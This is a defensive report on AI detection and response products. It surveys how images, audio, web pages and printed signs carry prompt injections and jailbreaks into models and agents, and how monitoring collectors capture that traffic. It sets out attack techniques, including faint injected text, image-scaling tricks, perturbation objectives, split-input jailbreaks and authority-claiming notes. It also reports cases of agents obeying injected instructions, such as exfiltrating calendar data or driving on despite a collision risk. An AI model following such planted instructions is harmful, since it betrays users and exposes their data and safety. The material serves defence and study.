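# AI Detection and Response (AIDR): Defending Deployed AI Systems Against Attacks Through Images, Audio and Text

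## What is AI detection and response, and what does it protect?

AI detection and response (AIDR) is security software that monitors AI systems in use, detects attacks and policy violations, and responds by raising an alert or by changing or blocking the traffic. It covers chatbots, applications that companies build on language models, and agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser, files or a mailbox. The name is modeled on endpoint detection and response, an older kind of product that protects laptops and servers.

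Such software has to catch, for example, instructions hidden in a hospital scan. Suppose a doctor uploads a CT image to an AI assistant and asks for a description. The image came on a disc from an outside radiology practice, and before it reached the doctor, a third party added a line of text in a shade so close to the background that the doctor does not notice it. The text is an instruction to name the organ but state that it looks healthy. The assistant follows the instruction, although the scan shows a tumour.

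*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on four models with 18 medical images, each showing a confirmed malignant lesion. GPT-4o missed the lesion in 22% of its answers without the injected instruction and 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. These figures combine three versions of the attack, which placed the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image, or in an image sent just before it. Nearly invisible text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. As a crude form of detection, the researchers also told a second copy of the model to search the image for malicious content and correct the first answer if necessary. This did not help GPT-4o, Reka Core or Claude 3 Opus.

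Eighteen images is a small set and the models date from 2024, so the percentages don't predict how current products would perform. However, the weakness persisted in somewhat newer models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put misleading captions into surgical video. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four models they tested, answered 80% of questions correctly on clean clips and 50% when the caption stayed on screen throughout. False alarms were as easy to produce as missed findings. On clips without bleeding, a caption claiming there was bleeding cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 3%.

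### Why the model has no boundary between data and instructions

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as text, images and audio. In the usual design, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns these into lists of the same length. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the picture as a single sequence, and repeatedly computes the most likely next token until the answer is complete. The conversion preserves words printed in the picture so that the model can transcribe things like invoices and road signs.

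Nothing in a language model's input reliably marks which parts are commands and which are material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this weakness with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless application passes them to the database, which executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never executes the contents. Language models have no such separation. Developers can make attacks harder by wrapping outside content in markers or training the model to give priority to the developers' instructions, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He advises builders to treat the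 model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own.

In the surgical study, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. The injected caption made those descriptions less accurate too, and they conclude that the text affects how the models process the scene as well as their final answer. A model's written steps are only weak evidence about its internal computation, but the result at least counts against relying on step-by-step reasoning to expose the conflict between caption and image. When asked to reason this way, one model resisted the caption better and another did worse.

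### The basic kinds of attack

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above. The chatbot disclosed the instructions Microsoft had given it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the input in content that the model reads for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI assistant to approve the candidate for interview. The doctored scan is also an indirect prompt injection.

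A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. For example, a user who is refused instructions for building a weapon might ask for the same instructions as dialogue in a novel. Many writers count jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. For a defender, the useful difference is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas the user in an indirect injection is usually a victim who has done nothing suspicious.

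An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an input, often invisible to people, that alters a model's output. It doesn't have to contain words. *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response* (Avendano, 2022) describes how the security company HiddenLayer attacked a model that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. The attack program changed one pixel in each of a batch of copies, submitted them, kept the changes that most reduced the model's confidence, and combined those changes into the next batch. One altered pixel was enough to flip the label.

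### Endpoint detection and response as the model

An endpoint is a device such as a laptop or a server. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each device and continuously sends a record of activity, known as telemetry, to a central system. The record shows which programs started, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted. Detection rules and statistical models score that activity. When a score is high, an analyst traces the activity back to its source, for example from a strange network connection to the program that opened it, and then to the email attachment that launched the program. The analyst or the software can respond by stopping the program or cutting the device off from the network.

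The whole cycle also applies to AI. Durutlic's *What Is AIDR?*, a guide from the agent-security company Zenity, proposes that security teams treat the agent as the new endpoint. The software records an agent's decisions, tool use, changes to stored memory and the order in which these happen, rather than processes, file access and network activity. David C, who has no product to sell, similarly suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones.

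Signature matching does not carry over from antivirus software to AI detection and response. Antivirus software can identify a known malicious file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. Every exact copy has the same hash, so once one company has found the file, all the others can block it. A malicious prompt has no such stable fingerprint, although CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, often calls prompts the new malware. David C warns against filters that block known phrases because an attacker can reword a prompt endlessly. Images are harder still, because changing a few pixels produces a new hash but leaves the written instruction just as legible to the model. The nearest equivalent to a signature library is a catalogue of attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) reports that the company's own catalogue has more than 200 entries. Each entry describes a technique,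 but a detector still has to recognise that technique in new wording.

EDR tools stopped relying on hashes long ago and now look at behaviour, but behaviour is also harder to judge in an AI system. ZeroThreat's *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)*, a guide from a company that sells security testing, describes a hypothetical support agent that can read customers' tickets and query a database. An attacker opens a ticket whose text tells the model to include internal account identifiers the next time it summarises the queue. The agent retrieves the ticket and queries the database under its own valid account, with correctly formed requests. To an endpoint tool, this looks like a permitted program doing its normal work. Only someone who reads the ticket and the later query together can see the attack. An agent's normal behaviour also changes whenever its developers edit its instructions, give it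 a new tool or switch to another version of the model.

### How the term developed

The first product in this line, Machine Learning Detection and Response (MLDR), protected conventional machine-learning models, which classify or score things rather than converse. Its founders, Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, had worked together at Cylance, an antivirus company whose product depended on such a model. In 2019, by Avendano's account, an attacker found a universal bypass, a way to alter almost any malicious program so that the model rated it safe. The three founded HiddenLayer in March 2022 and launched MLDR on 19 July (HiddenLayer, 2022). SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform* called it the first of what might become a new breed.

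Avendano makes the comparison with EDR explicitly. (The heading of that October 2022 post contains the words "AI Detection and Response", but its text uses "MLDR" throughout.) Every model of this kind first converts its input, whether image, sound or text, to numbers. The MLDR client sends those numbers and the model's prediction to HiddenLayer's service, which never receives the original picture or document. The service looks for the traces that attack programs leave in traffic. The one-pixel attack, for instance, requires large batches of nearly identical images. The customer can then slow down or block the sender, or return altered scores so that the attacker cannot work out the model's decision boundary.

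This approach suits attacks that need many queries. But a hidden instruction in a CV can succeed on the first request, and unless the attacker practised on the same system, there is no burst of similar queries to detect. Protecting language models therefore required a different product, or at least a considerable extension of the old one. On 19 March 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced AI Detection and Response for Generative AI as part of the platform formerly known as MLDR. According to the announcement, the product intercepts traffic to and from applications built on language models and can block a harmful exchange or alert the security team.

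The start-up Pangea also used the name, for a product that grew out of its services for developers. SiliconANGLE's *Pangea expands AI security offerings with AI Guard and Prompt Guard* (2025) reported that in February 2025 Pangea released two services that developers could call from their own applications. One of them, AI Guard, filtered out sensitive data and unwanted content. On 29 July the company launched Pangea AI Detection and Response. SiliconANGLE's *Pangea launches AI Detection and Response* (2025) describes a product built around AI Guard with three additions: sensors in browsers, applications, agents, gateways and cloud systems, a common engine for policy and detection, and a console for analysts.

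Seven weeks later, on 16 September 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it would buy Pangea and deliver "the industry's first complete" AIDR. HiddenLayer and Pangea had already launched products under that name, so the claim depends on the word "complete". CrowdStrike says Falcon AIDR, named after its Falcon platform, became generally available on 15 December 2025. CRN's *CrowdStrike Debuts AI Detection And Response* confirms that the product grew out of the Pangea purchase and quotes CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, who hopes to repeat for AI what the company did with EDR.

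On 1 September 2026 CrowdStrike introduced Falcon Guardian. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) calls it the expanded successor to Falcon AIDR, and CrowdStrike (2026) says it includes Falcon AIDR's functions. Guardian also inventories the agents on a company's devices, controls which may run, and links an agent's activity to what then happens in the operating system. Documents about Falcon AIDR from before that date describe an earlier stage of the same product line.

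Zenity has used the term chiefly for agents. It listed AIDR as one part of its security platform for agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Durutlic's guide treats prompt filtering as separate from AIDR and lesser, because it checks only what enters and leaves the model and misses the steps in between. Each vendor's definition fits what that vendor sells, so two products sold as AIDR may do quite different things. HiddenLayer started from a model's inputs and outputs, Zenity defines AIDR by what agents do, and CrowdStrike, whose software already runs on many devices, now argues that security should be enforced at the endpoint.

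### What falls under AIDR and what does not

In its account of the Pangea deal, CrowdStrike (2025) divides the field into two areas: the use of AI by a company's staff, including unapproved tools (known as shadow AI), and the AI that the company builds into its own applications and agents. Some of what an AIDR product catches is therefore not an attack. For example, an employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot has probably broken a policy, and the same software that looks for injected instructions can redact the records or stop the message.

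In this report, AIDR means protecting AI systems, but the term can also mean using AI to defend other systems. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to AIDR* mixes the two meanings. It describes detecting malicious prompts and monitoring agents, then describes AI that sorts through security alerts and plans the response to ordinary intrusions. ZeroThreat makes a related distinction between attacks on AI systems and attacks in which criminals use AI, for example to write phishing emails, and uses AIDR only for the former. That seems right, because an email filter can be improved to catch machine-written phishing, whereas catching an injected instruction in a document that an agent retrieves requires telemetry that older tools do not collect.

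A guardrail is a check that a developer builds into one application, typically a call to a filter before the prompt reaches the model and another before the answer reaches the user. Pangea used the same detection technology both as a guardrail, called AI Guard, and as part of AIDR. AI Guard protected whichever application called it. In AIDR, the technology received traffic from many applications and from employees' browsers, applied one policy to all of them, and kept a record that let analysts connect events across them. A company that runs a single chatbot may get most of AIDR's benefit from a guardrail with decent logs.

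Testing before release can show whether an attack would succeed if nothing blocked it. If an AIDR product blocks an agent's attempt to read another customer's records, the alert does not show whether the database would have returned them. A tester can find out by making the same request, and if the records come back, developers can fix the access check before an attacker reaches it. ZeroThreat has a commercial reason to stress this point, but it is right that a company that skips testing ends up relying on runtime detection to guard against faults it could have removed.

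However, testing cannot create the missing boundary inside the model, and David C says that no product can either. He advises designing systems to limit the damage. He takes his rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not be able to use.

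## How can an image or a sound carry an attack into an AI system?

An image or a recording can carry an attack in two ways. It can contain a message, in words or symbols, that the model treats as an instruction. It can also contain small computed changes that push the model towards a certain output but contain no message a person could read or hear.

The file also changes on its way to the model. The user sees or hears the original, but the application may shrink the picture, extract its text or convert the recording before the model's encoder turns the result into numbers. An attack can be obvious in one version and absent from another, so a detector's chance of catching it depends heavily on which version the detector receives.

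### Written instructions in an image

The simplest method is to put text in the picture. The text may be as conspicuous as a caption or a road sign, or so faint that the user notices only the picture. In the doctored scans that Clusmann and colleagues tested, the faint text had a brightness of 23 on a background of 6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Making text hard for people to see can also make it hard for some models to read, and faint text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions when the text was conspicuous and 14% when it was faint, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. The 14% is lower than the 35% that Claude 3 Opus missed with no attack, probably because the sample was small.

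The same trick worked on Comet, a publicly available AI browser from Perplexity that lets a user take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions on a page in faint light blue text on yellow, so the page looked ordinary to the user. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question, without distinguishing the two. The model then used the browser's tools as the attacker wanted. Because the browser can act in accounts where the user is logged in, hidden instructions could make it act in the user's email or bank account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October.

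They also tested another AI browser, Fellou, which partly resisted hidden text but followed instructions printed visibly on a page. The user only had to ask Fellou to open the page, not summarize it, because the browser sent the page's contents to the model as soon as it opened the page. This is indirect prompt injection through ordinary page text rather than an image, but it shows that an attacker gains little by hiding instructions when the user has handed the task to an agent and isn't looking.

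Written instructions leave the clearest trace of any attack in this section because the words are in the pixels, and text-recognition software (optical character recognition, or OCR) can often extract them for a text detector to score. But harmless images also contain a lot of text, which makes attacks harder to pick out. In their surgical study, Zhang and colleagues disguised the false caption as a readout from a medical device. GPT-o4-mini-high, their name for OpenAI's o4-mini at a high reasoning setting, recognised bleeding in 80% of the clips that showed it, but in only 50% when the readout was added. The conspicuous caption reduced that model's recognition rate no more than the disguised one did. The other three models performed better with the disguised caption than with the conspicuous one.

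In video, an attack's effect can also depend on when it appears and for how long. Zhang and colleagues found that a brief caption at the start of a clip cut o4-mini's accuracy over all tasks from 65% to 44%, and one at the end cut it to 39%. A caption shown throughout cut it to 24%. The brief captions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by less than ten percentage points. A detector that checks only occasional frames to save computation could miss a brief caption.

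### Images that change when the system shrinks them

Many applications shrink large images before sending them to the model to save computation. Suppose an application reduces a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour reduction, copies one pixel from each four-by-four block and discards the other fifteen. Someone who controls the copied pixels, which make up 6.25% of the original, therefore controls the entire image the model receives, while the remaining pixels still show the user a normal photograph.

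Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic reduction, blend neighbouring pixels instead of picking one. They give some pixels more weight than others, so they have the same weakness in a less extreme form. The effect is a form of aliasing, in which a different pattern can appear when software samples a fine pattern too coarsely.

Security researchers first used image scaling to attack older computer-vision systems, which required every image to have a fixed size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, applied the technique to prompt injection, using pictures that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once the application shrinks them. Its main demonstration was on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. The user uploaded an image and asked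 for nothing suspicious, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

The theft depended on a setting as well as on image scaling. Trail of Bits used the default configuration for the Zapier connection, in which the assistant approved every tool call without asking the user. The image got the instruction to the model, and this setting let the model act on it. A confirmation request would at least have given the user a chance to notice an unexplained email.

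Trail of Bits also got the scaling attack to work on Gemini's web interface and programming interface, on Google's developer platform Vertex AI, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would not have seen the image the model processed. The attacker has to know which method a product uses to shrink images, and the details differ between software libraries. Trail of Bits showed that these products were vulnerable in August 2025 but gave no success rates, and the companies may have since changed how they resize images.

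The hidden instruction shows up in the shrunken copy of the image, and OCR on the uploaded file may find no words. An AIDR product that inspects the upload before the application resizes it checks a different picture from the one the model receives. An analyst who later opens the logged original would have to shrink it in exactly the same way to find the instruction. Trail of Bits recommends that applications refuse oversized images rather than shrink them or, failing that, show the user a preview of the model's copy.

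Attackers could also abuse conversions other than image shrinking. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the abstract of a talk on the same research, lists audio transformations and other preprocessing steps as routes for prompt injection.

### Adversarial perturbations

For images, the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation is

x′ = x + δ, where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

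Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered image. δ (delta) is a list of the same length that gives the change to each value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change in that list, ignoring whether it goes up or down. The limit on that change is ε (epsilon), which the attacker sets low enough that a person won't notice the alteration. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

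Each change is tiny, but there are a great many of them. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, since each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. The attacker looks for the combination of changes that makes the desired output most likely:

choose δ to maximise P(y* | x + δ, p)

where p is the text that accompanies the image, y* is the output the attacker wants, and P is the probability that the model produces it. With a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the attacker can calculate how each pixel value affects that probability. Without the weights, the attacker can send many slightly different images and compare the answers, or prepare the image on a public model and hope that it also works on the target. HiddenLayer's one-pixel attack used a different definition of "small", limiting how many pixels changed rather than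 how much each one did.

The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. *SPIRIT* (2025) put harmful requests to the speech model Qwen2-Audio in plain speech, and none succeeded. Adding random noise made no difference, but adding computed noise raised the success rate to 79%, and to 92% on a second model, LLaMA-Omni. A detector that only measures how noisy a file is would struggle to tell this attack from a poor recording.

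An image or recording altered by small perturbations seems normal to a person, and OCR and transcription have nothing to find. A defender can look only for the statistical pattern of the changes and their effect on the model. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHAI* that small perturbations often fail in the physical world, where noise and changing conditions alter the camera's input. They suit an attacker who can deliver a file directly, for example as an upload or an image on a web page. To attack robots and vehicles, Burbano and colleagues instead used signs that anyone can read.

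### Pictures that convey a command without words

A picture puzzle can carry a command without any text or computed noise. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes puzzles made by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In one, the team showed a model pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe. The model interpreted them as "print hello world" and wrote a program to do that. Another puzzle showed a cat and a document, and the model produced `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file's contents. The team also made a puzzle for deleting a file.

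NVIDIA attributes this to the way newer models combine their inputs. Some older systems first converted an image to text, so a filter could check the text before the model received it. NVIDIA describes Meta's Llama 4 as using early fusion, which means the model receives images and words as one sequence and represents a picture of a thing much as it represents the word for it. NVIDIA also says OpenAI's o-series models are good at decoding such messages because they were trained to solve visual puzzles.

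A row of icons that looks harmless to the user can carry a command that exists only in the combination of icons. OCR finds no text, and a detector that examines each icon separately misses the command. The command first appears as text in the model's output, as code or a tool call, so NVIDIA recommends checking outputs before anything runs and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

These demonstrations don't include success rates, so it is unclear how often a model working on an unrelated task would solve such a puzzle and act on the answer. NVIDIA concludes that OCR guardrails are becoming ineffective. That is true for this class of attack, but most measured image attacks use plain written text, which OCR can still find.

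### Sound

Older voice assistants transcribed speech and passed the text to a language model, so a text detector could check exactly what the model received. Newer audio models take in the sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some convert the sound to tokens, others convert it to continuous numerical features, and some do both. Using the sound directly preserves tone and background noise and reduces delay, but it leaves no transcript to check unless someone makes one separately, and that transcript may omit whatever is affecting the model.

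The simplest attack by sound is a spoken jailbreak. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared the same jailbreak method in text and in speech. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the method's success rate against GPT-4o Realtime was 44% in text and 58% in speech. On a second set, JailbreakBench, it was 40% in text and 67% in speech. The method also succeeded more often in speech against Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 2 to 13 percentage points. But Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly more resistant to speech than to text, so the paper's conclusion that audio models are systematically more vulnerable to speech is a little too strong.

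*AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio models, got very different results for OpenAI's models. It used a previously published set of voice jailbreaks developed against GPT-4o. OpenAI's models refused 97% to 99% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite refused 25%. The evaluators suggest that OpenAI may have patched this weakness after the attack became public. That would fit with the results for GPT-4o Realtime, although it is a different product from the models in *AHELM*. A high refusal rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will refuse new ones.

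Chen and colleagues studied attacks by a third party who can alter a recording but can neither hear nor change what the user asks about it. The recording might be a meeting, a music clip, or a video that an agent fetches on its own. This is harder than a jailbreak by the user, because the attack has to work whatever the user says, and the user must not notice it. The researchers trained their altered audio with many different user requests and shaped the changes to resemble reverberation, the natural echo of a room. This shows a limit of the ε definition, because an echo can change a sound wave considerably and still seem normal to a listener. The researchers therefore required the altered recording to score above a threshold for similarity to the original.

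The researchers tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing the user's request to misusing tools, in 13 models, including Kimi-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Voxtral-Mini and Phi-4-Multimodal. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests that had not been used to prepare the audio. They also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to run sensitive searches, download files from an attacker's server and email out a user's information. They reported the faults to both companies.

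An important restriction is that the attacker needs the model's weights. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because many companies publish the audio models they sell, or closely related ones. A company that publishes neither is presumably safer from this method, at least until someone shows that audio made to attack one model also works on unrelated models.

A listener hears only a recording with a slight echo, which is too common to be a good reason for an alert. However, the method makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its own response, and the model then acts on it as if the user had asked. An AIDR product that records the model's output as well as its input could therefore find the instruction in the output, even though it was missing from the transcript.

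*AudioJailbreak* (2025) gives an example of the same kind of attack on GPT-4o-Audio. A user asked how many stars are in our solar system, and the input also included an attacker's recording. The model ignored the unaltered recording and answered that there is one star, but when the recording was altered, it gave the attacker's answer instead. This single case shows only that the attack is possible on that model.

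An audio attack can also be inaudible. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) covers jailbreaks in near-ultrasonic sound, which is close to or above the highest frequencies people hear but which microphones can still pick up. The researchers tested the method at different distances and angles, with background noise and on several recording devices, and used a group of listeners to measure how noticeable it was. Their targets included Grok-4, DeepSeek and GLM-4-Air. Nobody in the room can report an attack they didn't hear, so an investigator has to rely on the recording.

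### Instructions divided between inputs

An attacker can also split a message so that no single part looks harmful. Burbano and colleagues describe FigStep, a jailbreak that moves forbidden text from the typed prompt into an image, so the typed part can be an innocent request about the picture. Chen and colleagues describe an audio counterpart called SSJ. The user spells a harmful word aloud and adds a typed instruction for the model to put the letters together.

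Both are jailbreaks, so the person who supplies the parts knows what they mean. The model receives the parts in one sequence and combines them. A product that sends text to one detector and images to another may find nothing, even though both detectors work correctly, because the trace of the attack is in the combination. The product has to keep the parts together to find it.

The parts of an attack can also arrive at different times. In one version of the oncology attack, Clusmann and colleagues put the instruction in one image and the scan in the next. A detector that checked only the second image would have found a clean scan. This version did less harm overall than putting the instruction in the scan itself. The researchers suggest this may be because the model's guardrails have more chance to intervene once the model has written the instruction out.

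### Tests on agents that use a screen

An attack can do more harm when the model can act. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases built on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. In each case the user gives the agent a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses. The attacker's instruction, such as to upload or delete a private file, appears on the page as a pop-up, a chat message or an email. A person would easily notice these instructions, but in this scenario nobody is watching.

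The researchers tested computer-use agents, which can control a whole machine, including its files, and browser-use agents, which can work only on websites. Three language models judged from each agent's log whether it had completed the malicious task, and the majority decided. The majority decision matched human judgements 95% of the time. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the malicious task, averaged over three runs, for five of the eight agents.

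| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4% | 12% | 0% | 51% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 32% | 37% | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100% | 98% | 97% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 97% | 84% | 97% | 77% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 97% | 84% | 84% | 73% | 47% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for computer use to the defences Anthropic builds into its own agent software. That may well be part of the explanation, but the two kinds of agent did not face the same test cases. The instructions were also in the page's code, where browser-use agents could read them as text. The figures near 100% are therefore good evidence that these agents follow instructions on a page, but weaker evidence that they follow instructions in images. The computer-use figures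 are more relevant here because those agents work from screenshots.

A malicious instruction was more likely to succeed when it resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user asked for a summary of them. This makes detection harder, because an unexpected email is easiest to spot when the agent has no reason to send any.

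### Tests on robots and vehicles

An attacker can reach a robot through its camera without access to its software. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues tested this in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), using a fruit-sorting task. They laid out plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, placed a printed note on the table and photographed the scene from above. Each model received the photograph and a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and returned a plan, which no robot carried out. They ran 5,670 trials, testing every combination of 21 notes (20 attacks and one harmless), three layouts, three commands and three models ten times.

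The notes succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Success varied widely between notes. Those that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from the system, the operator or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o, depending on the command. Gemini did worse when the operator's command spelled out the whole sorting rule. Notes that replaced the rule went from never succeeding to succeeding 38% of the time, apparently because there was now a rule to replace.

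The researchers asked each model to briefly explain its plan, and the explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. These explanations are valuable evidence of an attack if the system asks for them and someone keeps them. The researchers conclude that Qwen3-VL resisted mainly because it overlooked the notes, so more prominent ones might succeed. But they also report that it explicitly rejected the note in a fifth of the failed attacks, which doesn't fit that explanation very well.

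Burbano and colleagues got much higher rates by searching for the most effective sign, varying its wording and appearance. They assumed an attacker who knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can test signs on the model beforehand. In their physical test, a small robotic vehicle had to stop because another vehicle was directly in front of it. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the vehicle to continue in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the vehicle in front and 93% with the sign placed to the side. For InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign in front and 42% with it to the side. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could collide with something, then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

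Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 27% of the time on average in one study and around 90% of the time in the other. The tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attack. Samarakoon and colleagues averaged over a fixed list that included weak notes, while Burbano and colleagues measured the best sign they could find. When Burbano and colleagues simulated a drone choosing a landing site, their full method succeeded 73% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 26% for good wording in plain colours and 6% for poor wording in optimised colours.

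Attackers may not need to know the robot's task either. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose signs and where to place them without knowing the user's request or querying the deployed system. They report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation across ten models, and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, at varying distances and in varying light.

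A bystander can read a physical sign but may have no reason to connect it with the robot. Burbano and colleagues also succeeded with signs that many bystanders would not understand, written in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. They point out that an attacker could use a removable display and erase the message afterwards. The robot's camera frames might then be the only record of the attack, and that record would be lost if the monitoring system discarded them.

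### Newer models and real attacks

VPI-Bench, the paper-note study and *CHAI* all tested models from 2024 and 2025, even though the paper-note study appeared in August 2026, so their percentages can't be applied to the models that companies deploy now. Newer models are not always more resistant. In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted attacks much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but in VPI-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the three sites that used pop-ups.

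The demonstrations on Comet, Gemini CLI and the commercial voice agents are closer to real conditions because they went through the products' actual software, but they were still tests by researchers. None of the works described here documents a criminal using an image or a sound against a real victim, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AIDR product would encounter such an attack in ordinary traffic.

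## How does an AIDR product see a request and act on it?

An AIDR product captures a request, works out which rules apply, runs detectors on the content and returns a verdict, which other software enforces. CrowdStrike has published technical documentation for each of these steps in Falcon AIDR, so readers can follow a single request through the product. The documentation describes the product's design but does not establish how many attacks the product catches.

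### Where the product captures traffic

A collector captures AI traffic and passes it to the AIDR product. Its position determines whether the product can stop a request and which version of an image could reach the detectors. An inline collector holds the request until the product returns a verdict. An out-of-band collector works on a copy or a log, so the model has usually answered before the verdict arrives.

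CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview* shows which collectors can block, but not which version of an image each one receives. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from where each collector sits. It lists what could reach the collector, though the detectors may not be able to read all of it.

| Capture point | What it can block | Image it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Prompts; it only logs answers | The file the user selects, or a copy the web page has already shrunk |
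| Application code | Prompts and answers | The original or the resized copy, as the developer chooses |
| Gateway | Prompts and answers | The copy the application sends, before any resizing by the model's provider |
| Proxy for agent tools | Tool descriptions, calls and results | An image that a tool returns, but not one the user uploads |
| Network inspection on a Windows device | Nothing | Text only, because it skips file attachments |
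| Cloud logs | Nothing | Whatever the cloud service stored |
| OpenTelemetry | Nothing | Whatever the developer chose to record, possibly only text |
| Container sensor | CrowdStrike describes detecting malicious prompts, not blocking them | The copy in the application's call to the model |

Calling CrowdStrike's service from application code gives the developer the most control. The developer chooses where to make the calls, and can make them directly or through a toolkit such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA's *CrowdStrike AIDR integration* gives instructions). The application can shrink a picture first, then submit the exact copy it will send to the model. But someone has to add this code to every application, so it won't cover applications the security team doesn't know about.

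A gateway is a server through which a company routes its applications' calls to models, so one installation covers many applications. Portkey, one of seven gateways that CrowdStrike supports, sends each request and response to AIDR and then allows, blocks or redacts the content itself. If the model's provider shrinks a picture on its own servers, the gateway still receives the full-size version, and none of these collectors receives the shrunken copy, which is the one that matters in an image-scaling attack.

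The tool proxy uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can inspect a tool's output, where many indirect injections arrive, before the agent reads it, but it doesn't receive the user's prompt or the model's answer. CrowdStrike's collector for agents built in Microsoft Copilot Studio receives even less, analysing only the tool's name and parameters when it enforces a policy. It could therefore stop an agent from emailing a file without having any record of the image that contained the instruction to send it.

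Some coding agents also have hooks, points where the agent's software pauses and runs an outside check. CrowdStrike's collector for Claude Code uses hooks to block prompts and tool calls and to redact tool results. It doesn't record the model's standing instructions or answers, so if the model mentioned a malicious image in an answer, the collector's log wouldn't include it.

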